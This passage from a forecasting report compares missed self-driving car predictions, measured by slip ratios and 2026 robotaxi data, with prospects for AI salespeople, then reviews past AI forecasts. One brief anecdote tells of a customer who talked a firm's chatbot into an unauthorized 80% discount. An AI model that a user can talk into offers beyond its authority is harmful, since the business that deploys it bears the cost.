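| Musk, December 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | December 2017 | Tesla owners still have to supervise |
| Ford, August 2016 | A robotaxi without steering wheel or pedals, in high volume | 2021 | Ford never launched one |
| Lyft, September 2016 | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars | 2021 | People still drove nearly all of them |
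| Musk, October 2016 | A Tesla drives from Los Angeles to New York untouched | End of 2017 | Tesla did not make the drive |
| Musk, April 2019 | Over a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | None in 2020, about 1,300 in December 2026 |
| Musk, January 2025 | Paid, unsupervised rides in Austin | June 2025 | Began in June with a safety monitor in the car, and without one in January 2026 |
| Musk, July 2025 | Robotaxis for about half the US population | End of 2025 | Missed |
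| Musk, January 2026 | Robotaxis in dozens of major cities | End of 2026 | Eight cities in early November |

Google's forecasts were vaguer than Tesla's and came closer. Brin, one of Google's founders, said at the signing of California's self-driving law that you could count on one hand the years until ordinary people could experience the technology. In 2017 Waymo began giving rides to selected families in Phoenix, with an employee behind the wheel. Brin was right if such a ride counts as experiencing a self-driving car. Urmson, who led the project, said in a TED talk that his elder son would be old enough for a license in four and a half years, and that the team was committed to making sure he wouldn't need one. For that to come true, a family would need driverless cars wherever it lived, and in late 2019 hardly anyone had them.

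One of Google's target dates proved accurate. Korosec (2015), in *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years*, mentions that Google hoped to commercialize its self-driving technology by 2020. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened driverless rides to the general public in part of Phoenix in October 2020. People rarely mention this forecast, perhaps because modest forecasts that come true are less interesting.

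Musk's forecast in the same article had conditions that later retellings tend to leave out. He expected the technology to work, with a lower chance of an accident than a human driver has, in "approximately two years". He expected regulators to need about another year, and in some places five or more. Fifteen months earlier he had put the technology five or six years away, so his expected date had moved from about 2020 to the end of 2017. Musk also told Korosec that "demoware is easy" and that production software is hard, so he evidently knew that demonstrations can mislead, but his forecast was still far too early.

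Ford and Lyft made forecasts about business as well as technology. Ford promised in a press release to have a self-driving vehicle in high-volume commercial operation within five years. In 2022 it closed Argo AI, the self-driving firm it had backed with Volkswagen. John Zimmer, a founder of Lyft, wrote that self-driving cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years and that private car ownership would all but end in big American cities by 2025. This required cars that worked, companies that could build them in huge numbers, and millions of people willing to change their habits, so such a forecast can fail because adoption is slow even if the engineers succeed on time.

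Every year from 2018 to 2025, Musk predicted that some version of self-driving would arrive in less than two years. The forecasts that came true were mostly about narrow steps under Tesla's control. In June 2025, for example, Musk said a car would drive itself from the factory to a customer's home that month, and one did. In January 2026, he said production of the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel, would start in April, and it did, though very slowly.

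The table contains statements that became famous, often because they were wrong, and eight of its 15 rows are Musk's forecasts about Tesla, so it is not a fair sample of predictions about driverless cars. It shows how far off a confident forecast from inside the industry can be, but the share of rows that failed is a poor estimate of how often such forecasts fail in general.

### People who expected it to take longer

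Some experts were more cautious, including people who were building the cars. In November 2007, Sebastian Thrun co-led the Stanford team that came second in a 60-mile race for driverless cars organized by the US military's research agency. When CBS News asked about GM's plan two months later, Thrun called it technically attainable but was not confident that such cars would be in showrooms within a decade, because of basic regulations in many countries. The doubt about showrooms proved correct. The race had also shown reasons for caution, since one car nearly charged into a building and another pulled into a house's carport and parked. Thrun was generally optimistic about self-driving cars and started Google's project to develop them in 2009.

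Urmson also became more careful. In a speech in Austin a year after the TED talk, he said that newspapers put the technology anywhere from three to 30 years away, and that both were partly right because some places with good weather and easy roads would get it soon and others much later. This was a better forecast than any single date in the table, because it described a gradual spread from city to city. Gill Pratt, the head of Toyota's research institute, said in January 2017 that nobody in the industry was close to a car that could drive anywhere in any conditions. That was right at the time, and nearly ten years later it still seems right about cars on sale.

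The most cautious forecast, which may prove too cautious, came from Steven Shladover, an automation researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. He wrote in *Scientific American* in 2016 that fully automated cars able to drive in every situation would not arrive until 2075. That forecast can't be checked yet, but it would have been a poor guide to when driverless taxis would arrive, because they were operating within five years.

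### Driverless cars in late 2026

Waymo has the largest robotaxi service in the United States. It operated in 15 cities at the end of October, up from six metropolitan areas in February (Hong 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). Waymo reports more than half a million paid rides a week with about 4,000 cars (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Data from the state regulator support the company's rides figure, showing about 357,000 rides a week in California alone in September (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

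These services still cover small areas. Herger's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026) reproduces a list of Waymo's operating areas at the start of September, which range from about 350 square miles in Phoenix to 50 in Tampa. Together they cover roughly 1,600 square miles, about 0.05% of the country's land. The share of Americans who live there is much larger, because the areas are in big cities, but most people can't yet take a driverless car from home to work. New cities also open in stages. San Diego and Tampa got their first Waymo rides on September 1, and six weeks later Waymo announced in *From the road* (2026) that anyone there could hail a ride.

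Remote staff still help Waymo's cars, and in California they assisted a stopped car about four times for every 100 rides in the third quarter, by Hubbard's figures. The company also kept its cars off freeways for more than two months, until the end of July. This report counts the cars as fully self-driving because nobody inside has to be ready to drive, but a strict judge could disagree because they have remote helpers. A similar dispute exists over whether an AI seller may pass difficult customers to a person.

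Tesla's robotaxi service is smaller than Waymo's and harder to measure. Waymo had passed 200 million autonomous miles by August. Tesla had passed 10 million by December 2, when it had more than 1,300 robotaxis, the great majority in Texas and Florida (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). Tesla did not say how many of those miles a person supervised. It had reported just over one million unsupervised miles by September 3, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*).

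The number of cars is an unreliable guide to the service customers get. In mid-November Tesla had 1,507 driverless vehicles registered in Texas, more than Waymo's 1,321, but a registered car may not be carrying passengers yet (IT之家, *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半*, 2026). According to the same report, from a Chinese technology site, Tesla's Model Y robotaxis in Dallas began running at all hours with nobody in the driver's seat on November 11. In Houston, Tesla had only 34 cars for its whole service area in late October (Lambert, *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion*, 2026).

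Chinese companies, including Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide, also sell driverless rides. Baidu reported that its service, Apollo Go, passed 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025. That figure is more than a year old, but it shows that driverless taxis don't depend on one company or one country's rules.

Privately owned cars are much further behind. Tesla still calls its system "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and the driver has to watch the road. Mercedes-Benz has sold a system that lets drivers look away in slow highway traffic, but they must take over when the system alerts them. No company appears to sell a car that can make an ordinary journey with nobody ready to drive. Whether self-driving cars have arrived as of December 2026 therefore depends on whether the question is about driverless taxis, which operate in Phoenix, or cars that people can buy.

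### Calculating the slip ratio

"Late" can mean a month or a decade, so a forecaster who wants to learn from these cases needs a number. The slip ratio compares the time an achievement really took with the time the forecast allowed:

slip ratio = time from forecast to achievement / time from forecast to date named

A forecast that comes true on time has a ratio of 1. One that allowed four years for something that took six has a ratio of 1.5, and one that was too pessimistic has a ratio below 1. If the achievement still hasn't happened, dividing the time so far by the forecast time gives a minimum ratio, which rises every day.

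GM's executives said in January 2008 that self-driving cars could be ready for sale within a decade. Almost 19 years have passed, so the ratio of actual to predicted time is at least 18.9 / 10, or about 1.9. In December 2015, Musk predicted complete autonomy within two years. Eleven years have passed and Tesla's customers still have to supervise, so the ratio is at least 11 / 2, or 5.5. Including the extra year for regulators extends his forecast to three years and lowers the ratio to about 3.7.

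Both calculations define success as a self-driving car that a customer can own. The next table shows how the ratio changes with easier definitions. One is a driverless service open to everyone in a single city, which Waymo had in Phoenix in October 2020. Another is the same service in three cities, which Waymo reached in November 2024 by adding Los Angeles to Phoenix and San Francisco. Success by any company counts under every definition. The table leaves out forecasts about market share, fleet size or a particular demonstration.

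| Forecast | Horizon | Robotaxi in one city | Robotaxi in three cities | Car that customers can buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM, 2008 | 10 years | 1.3 | 1.7 | At least 1.9 |
| Brin, 2012 | 5 years | 1.6 | 2.4 | At least 2.8 |
| Urmson, 2015 | 4.5 years | 1.2 | 2.1 | At least 2.6 |
| Google, 2015 | 5 years | 1.0 | 1.8 | At least 2.2 |
| Musk, 2015 | 2 years | 2.4 | 4.4 | At least 5.5 |
| Ford, 2016 | 5 years | 0.8 | 1.6 | At least 2.1 |
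| Median | | About 1.25 | About 2 | At least 2.4 |

The choice of definition roughly doubles the typical ratio, even though the forecasts and the history are the same. A public robotaxi arrived sooner than Ford had predicted, but a competitor built it, and Ford gave up. The forecast failed for an investor in Ford, but a taxi driver in Phoenix who used it to predict when driverless competition would arrive would have expected it only slightly too late. Someone wondering whether to train as a salesperson is in the taxi driver's position, because it makes little difference to them which company's AI matches a competent salesperson first.

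The best guide to which column to use is the forecast's own wording, and the choice should be made before seeing which column supports one's view. GM and Musk forecast cars that people could buy. Google's three forecasts and Ford's were roughly about a service open to the public, although it is generous to count service in a single city as fulfilling Urmson's. On that basis, the six ratios are 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.6, at least 1.9 and at least 5.5.

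### What unfinished forecasts do to an average

The last two of those ratios are still rising. Averaging only the four finished cases, because only they have a final answer, is misleading because it leaves out the cases that are taking longest. The average of those four is 1.15, which would suggest that forecasts about driverless cars were only slightly optimistic.

Including GM's and Musk's forecasts at their present minimum ratios raises the average to 2.0. That is still too low, because those minimums are calculated as if a driverless car went on sale today. If such cars go on sale at the end of 2030, GM's ratio will be 2.3, Musk's will be 7.5 and the average will be 2.4, but the average has no upper limit if they never go on sale.

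The median, the middle value, is much steadier. With six cases, it is halfway between the third and fourth ratios, 1.2 and 1.6, which gives 1.4. It will stay at 1.4 however long GM's and Musk's cars take, because both ratios are already in the upper half. Medical researchers often report median survival for the same reason when some patients are still alive at the end of a study.

With so few cases, the median can change a lot when one forecast is reclassified. If Ford's forecast counts as unfinished because Ford never built the vehicle, its ratio rises from 0.8 to at least 2.1, and the median rises to at least 1.75. Six forecasts about one technology, several of them from people who knew each other and read the same news, can't give a precise correction factor. They are reasonable evidence that the typical ratio was above 1 and that a few forecasts were much further off than the rest.

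Very recent forecasts can distort an average in the other direction. A two-year forecast made last month has an elapsed ratio of about 0.04. Counting that as a result would make the record look more accurate than it is, so a forecast should enter the calculation only once it has come true or its date has passed. But among recent forecasts with long horizons, this rule lets in the early successes before any of the failures. It is safer to count all the forecasts from a given period whose dates have passed.

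### The same date can give very different ratios

GM's forecast pointed to about January 2018 and Musk's to December 2017. For cars on sale, both are now almost nine years late, yet GM's ratio is 1.9 and Musk's is 5.5. The ratios differ only because GM made its forecast in 2008, about ten years ahead, while Musk made his in 2015, about two years ahead.

The slip ratio is useful, even though this makes it look unfair to Musk, because it measures the factor by which a forecaster misjudged the remaining time. Musk had seen eight more years of progress than GM's executives had, and his error was still much larger by this measure. For someone planning a career, who needs to know how long is left, "two years" in 2015 was a worse answer than "ten years" in 2008.

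Short horizons also produce large ratios from small delays. In January 2025 Musk promised unsupervised paid rides in Austin by June, about five months away. Tesla started the service in June with a safety monitor in the passenger seat, and removed the monitor from some cars about 12 months after the forecast. The ratio is 2.4, worse than GM's so far, though the delay was only about seven months. A fair comparison therefore uses the delay in years as well as the ratio, and forecasts with similar horizons.

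Companies with a working service still miss short deadlines. Waymo planned to start paid rides in London in September 2026, but it had no permit by the middle of that month (Popa, 2026, *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas*), and Stumpf described the London service as still in testing in late October. In February the company said that new funding would help it enter more than 20 additional cities during 2026. By late October it had added about nine, which is fast growth but less than half of what it planned, with two months left.

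Musk forecast that Tesla's robotaxi service would reach "dozens of major cities" by December 31, 2026. In early November the company put its total at eight, as 新浪汽车's *特斯拉称其无人驾驶网约车服务已上线得州沃斯堡* (2026) reported. Musk had also predicted, in April 2025, that millions of Teslas would be driving fully autonomously in the second half of 2026. That forecast is almost certain to fail, because at the start of December Tesla had about 1,300 robotaxis and its private cars still needed supervision.

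A better test of whether the industry's forecasts have improved will come at the end of 2027. Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by then, five times its October fleet (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). The technology already works in 15 cities, so the forecast is mainly about manufacturing, permits and demand. Its horizon is a little over 14 months, so if Waymo reaches 20,000 cars in June 2028 instead, the slip ratio will be about 1.4.

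## Why driving forecasts missed, and whether selling is like driving

Driverless cars were late mainly because they had to handle rare situations almost without fail, and a good demonstration is poor evidence that a car can do that. This is much less of a problem in web-chat selling, where handling a conversation badly usually just loses a sale. It is more of a problem in long business sales than in web chat, because one mistake can ruin months of work.

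### Rare situations

The perfect ride that impressed Andrej Karpathy lasted about half an hour. Electrek (2025), a news site about electric vehicles, reports that the ride covered streets and highways around Palo Alto and that nobody had to intervene.

Suppose the ride covered 15 miles. A car that makes a serious mistake every five miles on average would still complete a ride that long without one about 5% of the time, so the perfect ride was good evidence only that the car averaged more than five miles between serious mistakes. Human drivers do far better. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND study by Kalra and Paddock (2016), puts the American rate at 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or one every 526,000 miles.

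Many of the hardest mistakes to remove happen in rare situations, such as a mattress falling off a truck or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. *"Curse of Rarity" for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) attributes the difficulty to the rarity of dangerous events, combined with the huge number of variables in any traffic scene. A developer can record millions of ordinary miles and still have few examples of dangerous events. The paper compares this with diagnosing a rare disease, which is hard to do reliably for much the same reason.

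The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), also blamed these "edge cases" for the delay. He was at a conference in 1987 where a German researcher announced that a car had driven itself on the autobahn at 90 km/h, so cars had been capable of impressive average performance for decades. According to an article Brooks quotes, Uber in 2019 was far from its goal of having safety drivers intervene only once every 13 miles. Of all the proposed causes, edge cases have the best evidence.

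Customers say strange things too, but a seller can mishandle some of them and still succeed. A taxi service that crashed on 5% of its trips would soon have to close, whereas an AI that matched people in 95% of sales conversations and lost every sale in the strangest 5% would sell about 5% less, which is within the one-tenth margin for web chat.

In a long business sale, small risks of a fatal mistake add up. Suppose a deal takes 60 exchanges with the buyer, and in each one the AI has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake that a human seller would have avoided. The AI would lose about 45% of the deals it should have won (1 − 0.99^60). To lose fewer than a fifth of them, it would have to keep that chance below about 0.4% per exchange.

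### How much failure people accept

In 2013, the United States had one road death for every 92 million miles driven. A car can therefore drive very well by everyday standards and still be far too dangerous. Karpathy told Dwarkesh Patel that the gap between a demonstration and a product is especially large where the consequences of failure are too severe, and he gave driving as the main example.

People also seem to demand more of machines than of each other. In the Governors Highway Safety Association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* (2026), the association's head, Jonathan Adkins, complains that we have expected driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

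The standard for a competent salesperson is much lower than the standard for a driver. The chat staff in Tannenbaum's trial failed in almost nine out of ten conversations, so an AI that failed just as often would match them. A customer who leaves without buying can also come back later. Developers can let an AI practice on real customers and learn from the sales it loses, but carmakers can't let cars cause fatal crashes in order to learn from them.

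This freedom depends on having plenty of customers. A supplier of airport baggage systems might have only 30 possible buyers and can't use ten of them for practice. Some failures also do harm beyond a single sale. In the Chinese debt-collection experiment, borrowers who first heard from an AI were still slightly more likely to pay late a year afterward, and a buyer who catches a seller in a false claim may never come back.

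### Proving that a car is safe

Even a car that is safe enough needs a huge number of miles to prove it. Kalra and Paddock started with the easiest possible test, in which the car never has a fatal crash. If F is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. The test should be long enough that a car no safer than the limit would pass only 5% of the time:

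(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3.0 / F

With the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the limit, this gives:

n ≈ (3.0 / 1.09) × 100 million ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Google's cars drove about 1.3 million miles on their own between 2009 and 2015.

The test is also very hard to pass. A car exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over 275 million miles, so it would fail 95% of the time. A car would have to be about 13 times safer than human drivers to have an 80% chance of passing. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

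Showing that a self-driving car is better than a human driver takes far longer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if a car's death rate were 20% below the human rate, it would have to drive more than 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of proving it, which would take their 100 cars about 500 years. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that a car's injury rate is no worse than the human rate.

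In a post on a mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a safety researcher objects that the calculation considers only the miles driven. Nobody would build such a car without good reasons to think it safe, and those reasons are also evidence. But the researcher concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove, because confidence after a safe test still depends heavily on how much confidence was justified before it.

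Waymo opened its service in Phoenix in 2020, long before it had driven 275 million miles without a driver, so the difficulty of proving safety didn't make launching impossible. It more likely slowed companies' expansion and made regulators wary.

For web chat, the problem almost disappears, because purchases are common and busy websites can supply enough conversations within months. Business sales are much more like driving. One software company would need 21 years for a strict trial, longer than the 12.5 years for Kalra and Paddock's 100 cars.

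### What the safety data show in 2026

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports driving more than four million miles a week, so it must have passed 275 million in July. Reaching that distance doesn't complete the proof, because the calculation also requires that there were no deaths. Waymo's published figures combine deaths with serious injuries, and the company says it hasn't driven enough to get a statistically significant result for deaths alone.

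The results for injuries are much clearer. Waymo's cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The figures imply about three such crashes instead of 58. Crashes with any injury were 82% less common.

Waymo did this analysis itself, though outsiders can download the data and check it. It leaves out freeways, and the cities it covers get hardly any snow. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo's cars sometimes travel empty, which reduces the number of people who can get hurt. But airbags also went off 82% less often in its crashes, and that doesn't depend on whether anyone is in the Waymo.

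The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, checked the claim independently. Its study, *Waymo's Driverless Cars Crash Less Often than People* (2026), covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read hundreds of crash reports and kept only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The advantage was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the cars did 4% worse, but they drove few miles there.

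No other company voluntarily discloses the mileage figures needed to calculate a crash rate, so these results are not evidence about the safety of other companies' robotaxis, including Tesla's.

On this evidence, Waymo's cars were at least as safe as ordinary drivers in the areas where they operated at some point between 2021 and 2024, when few Americans could ride in one. Much of the remaining delay in self-driving cars came after they had matched human drivers. A forecast of when AI will match a competent salesperson should therefore allow less time than a forecast of when most firms will use AI to sell.

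### Regulation and liability

Regulation probably explains where driverless services started better than why they were late. Tesla runs cars without a safety monitor in Texas and Florida but still puts a safety driver in every car in the San Francisco area. If law had been the main obstacle, driverless services would have appeared early wherever the rules were loosest. But according to Brooks, every trial on public roads worldwide still had a safety person in the vehicle in May 2019.

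A company generally needs no permit to put a sales chatbot on its website, although disclosure laws may apply. It can still be liable for what the chatbot tells people, as Air Canada was.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt went to the airline's website to book flights between Vancouver and Toronto. The site's chatbot said that customers who had already traveled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied in time, but the airline refused the discount.

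British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in 2024. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline is responsible for everything on its website, and that customers shouldn't have to check one part of the site against another. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The damages covered the difference between the fares Moffatt paid and the bereavement fares, so the chatbot's false promise cost the airline about as much as giving the discount would have.

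Courts elsewhere don't have to follow this ruling, and one in China ruled for a chatbot's developer. *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026) describes a chatbot that gave the wrong location for a university campus and offered the user 100,000 yuan if it was mistaken. The Hangzhou Internet Court held that an AI can't make a legally binding promise and that the developer had done enough by warning users about errors. But this was a general AI service answering a question about a university, so the ruling offers little reassurance to a shop whose chatbot misstates the shop's prices.

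Customers may also try to get a false promise. Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, recounts a social media post from February 2026 about a small British firm. A customer reportedly spent an hour talking the firm's chatbot into an 80% discount, then placed an order worth more than £8,000. The firm canceled the order and refunded the deposit. Hinojosa argues that firms should generally have to honor their chatbots' promises if they led customers to believe the chatbots had the authority to make them, though this customer's behavior made the case easy to decide in the firm's favor.

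Firms already carry this kind of risk with human staff. In KSL's *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise*, Katie Hass, the director of Utah's consumer protection division, compares blaming the chatbot to the old excuse of a rogue salesperson and says it won't work. Liability is therefore unlikely to keep AI out of selling. The new danger is that a chatbot with a wrong rule can give the same answer to everyone who asks. If 10,000 customers had each won the same damages as Moffatt, Air Canada would have owed about C$6.5 million.

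The formula used for deaths also applies to false promises. If an AI made no unauthorized offers in a web-chat trial's 12,400 conversations, its true rate would probably be below one in 4,100. A firm with a million chats a year could still face more than 200 such offers. A price filter like the one in Tannenbaum's trial can block many of them. Misstatements of policy, like the one about bereavement fares, are harder to catch.

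### Spreading from city to city

After opening in Phoenix, Waymo took two years to expand to San Francisco, another year to reach Los Angeles and one more to start on a small scale in Austin, according to IIHS. Each city needs cars with expensive sensors, places to charge and clean them, local staff and often new permits. This explains why forecasts seem to have missed by much more when the test is service in three cities instead of one, but it doesn't explain the wait for the first city.

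An AI seller can spread faster than a self-driving car because it needs no vehicles. Tannenbaum's agent ran on 100 websites during a five-month trial, whereas Waymo took six years to expand from one city to 15. Each shop still has to connect the agent to its catalog and ordering system, and a phone agent may need work on local accents and languages. This work will slow adoption, but it barely affects the web-chat milestone, which requires only ten companies.

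### Dates for investors

A company that names an early date can attract money, staff and customers long before anyone can check whether the date was right. At an event for Tesla's investors, for example, Elon Musk predicted a million robotaxis. This incentive made the forecasts too early but didn't delay the cars themselves, and outsiders can't tell how much of the error was sincere.

Not everyone with money at stake gave an early date. Kai-Fu Lee, a large investor in Chinese AI companies, promised to eat the million robotaxis if they appeared in 2020. Chris Urmson was running a self-driving startup when he said driverless cars would spread over the next 30 to 50 years. A financial interest is a reason to discount a forecast, but some insiders are still worth listening to.

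Firms that make AI sales agents have the same incentive, because they gain from persuading customers that human staff will soon be unnecessary. Some of these firms also run the trials. Forecasters should discount a vendor's predicted date much more than its trial results, because outsiders can at least examine the figures from a trial.

### The case for and against a similar delay

There is a good argument that selling will follow driving. By 2013 self-driving cars could already do most of what drivers do, but the small remainder took most of the next decade. AI sellers can now recommend products, answer objections and close small sales. Nobody has shown that they can win over a stranger who has just learned that the caller is a machine, keep a customer for years, or guide a purchase through a committee. If those parts of the job turn out to be as hard for AI as rare events on the road were,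 the current results are as misleading as Karpathy's perfect ride.

This argument is weak for web chat, where the evidence is much better than one ride with a friendly passenger. Tannenbaum's trial included rude, confused and undecided visitors in whatever numbers they chose to chat, and it recorded what they bought. This is closer to the data Waymo collected after it opened to the public. The argument is strong for long business sales, where the evidence consists of good performances in short conversations and nobody has published a trial.

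The best argument against a similar delay is that companies can safely use an imperfect AI seller. A person supervising a car has to stay alert and take over within seconds, and IIHS warns that the monotony wears down attention. A customer in a chat window can wait a minute while an employee reads the conversation. Firms can use AI early, pass difficult customers to people, and train the next version on what those people did. The milestones don't allow human help, so using AI this way wouldn't meet them, but it should make AI sellers improve faster than cars did.

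This argument assumes that firms notice the failures. A crash is obvious, and investigators can usually work out what happened. A customer annoyed by the AI may say nothing and buy elsewhere next year, leaving the firm with little to learn from. This matters most where repeat business is worth more than the first sale.

### Web chat, phone and business sales

The delays in self-driving cars give forecasters little reason to add years to the date for web chat, where failures do little harm, trials are quick, and the AI only has to match salespeople who usually fail to make a sale. The ban on unauthorized offers is the one part of the milestone that resembles driving, since a single such offer would break it.

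Phone selling is in between. A lost call costs little, and call centers make enough calls for a large trial. But in the Centerfield calls, the AI took the details and left the sale to a person, which resembles a robotaxi with an employee behind the wheel. Waymo took about three years to get from rides like that to driverless rides for the general public. The same step could be faster in phone selling, because removing the person puts sales at risk instead of lives. Customers' reaction to being told they are talking to an AI could slow it, and better engineering may not change that reaction.

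For long business sales, the timeline of self-driving cars is a fair guide and may be too optimistic. Waymo could collect millions of miles a week once its service had grown, while a supplier may close a few dozen large deals a year, each with different people and problems. AI will have fewer examples to learn from, and its developers will wait months to find out whether a change helped. Forecasters should allow for a long delay in these sales even if AI does well at selling by web chat and phone.

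## Checking the record of general AI forecasts

For most of the forecasts from the past decade that can be checked, AI arrived about when experts expected or sooner, especially in mathematics and programming. Driverless cars are the main exception. The common belief that AI always arrives later than experts forecast does hold for the most famous predictions from the 1950s and 1960s.

### The famous early forecasts

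Turing (1950) expected that "in about fifty years' time" a computer could play the imitation game so well that an average questioner would have at most a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes. In UC San Diego's Turing test, judges identified GPT-4.5 27% of the time when it played a persona and 64% of the time when it didn't, so it met Turing's standard either way. The results came out in 2025, 75 years after the forecast, so the slip ratio is at most 1.5. It could be lower, because an earlier program might have passed the same test. Turing was much further off about hardware. He thought about a billion binary digits of storage would be enough. LLaMa-3.1-405B, the other model that fooled most judges, has 405 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and needs at least 400 times that much storage.

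Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, made four predictions in a 1957 talk, which Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived* (2020) quotes. They said that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics considered beautiful. They also said that most theories in psychology would by then take the form of computer programs "or of qualitative statements", which is almost too broad to score. The chess forecast is easier to score because IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. That took 40 years instead of ten, so the slip ratio is 4.

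Simon is even better known for writing that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually cite his 1965 book, *The shape of automation for men and management*, but Muehlhauser's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016) traces the sentence to 1960. The forecast was badly wrong from either date. But the surrounding passage is milder, because Simon expected people to keep the work in which they had the greatest comparative advantage, including some services that depend on meeting face to face.

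The most extreme of these forecasts may have been invented. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as saying that a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying it and later said the quotation was made up. Muehlhauser found good reasons to distrust the reporter, Brad Darrach. Darrach called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a robot called Shakey could explore the moon for months, when it could barely travel down a straight corridor. Another researcher he interviewed also complained of invented quotations.

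But Minsky was an optimist. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, a forecast that also proved too early. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would start designing ever better machines by 1978, 16 years later. By 1970 he expected a machine far more intelligent than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was 24 years away.

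Other scientists were not convinced at the time. When Minsky and John McCarthy argued for optimism at a 1961 panel, John Pierce of Bell Labs replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought machines smarter than people were a long way off. Muehlhauser also found that the great majority of early AI publications gave no date, so the famous forecasts are a poor guide to what the field as a whole expected.

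### What researchers expected in 1972

The best evidence about the wider field is a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, published by the AI researcher Donald Michie. They estimated when computers would reach the intelligence of an adult human. According to Muehlhauser, 27% expected this within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% after more than 50 years. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* cautions that Michie wrote little about the method and that it isn't clear who ran the poll.

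Grace (2015) points out in *Michie and overoptimism* that the median answer in Michie's 1972 survey, 50 years, was longer than in almost every survey since. Respondents apparently had only five answers to choose from, so some may have rounded up from about 35 years. The median answer put the date at 2022. People still disagree about whether AI has reached adult human level, but even if it hasn't, the slip ratio so far is only about 1.1.

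The best-known collection of AI predictions has only 11 other entries from before 1980, so these respondents outnumber all the other early forecasters in it. Simon and Minsky were the most optimistic forecasters of the period, and judging it by them makes it look more optimistic than it was.

### Is AI always 20 years away?

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the old joke that AI is always about 20 years away. They took 95 predictions of human-level AI and reduced each to a single year. Of the 62 they classed as expert, 21 named a date 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better at predicting AI than non-experts. They also found little support for the theory that people predict AI will arrive around the end of their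 own lives, as only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was based on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the column they had used to identify experts recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction. Some people, including Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction, blamed a misunderstanding with Armstrong, and noted that Grace could find the error only because the two had published their data.

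Armstrong sorted the predictions again, this time by who had made them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that can do nearly anything a person can.

| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | 75 years ahead or more |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

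The habit of predicting AI in about 20 years therefore seems real, but it is strongest among people who chose to work on AGI or write about the future. People who think AGI is near have more reason to work on it. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) makes an educated guess that this selection effect moves the median forecast about two decades earlier. It also guesses that public statements are less than a decade more optimistic than survey answers, partly because people are more likely to publish exciting dates.

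Another weakness of the collection is that 46 of its 65 individual forecasts, by Muehlhauser's count, came from three groups: five were by early AI scientists, 18 were by futurists who mostly knew each other, and 23 were from one series of interviews. Armstrong and Sotala also counted each survey as a single prediction, so Michie's 67 researchers had no more influence on the result than one futurist.

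### How the large surveys work

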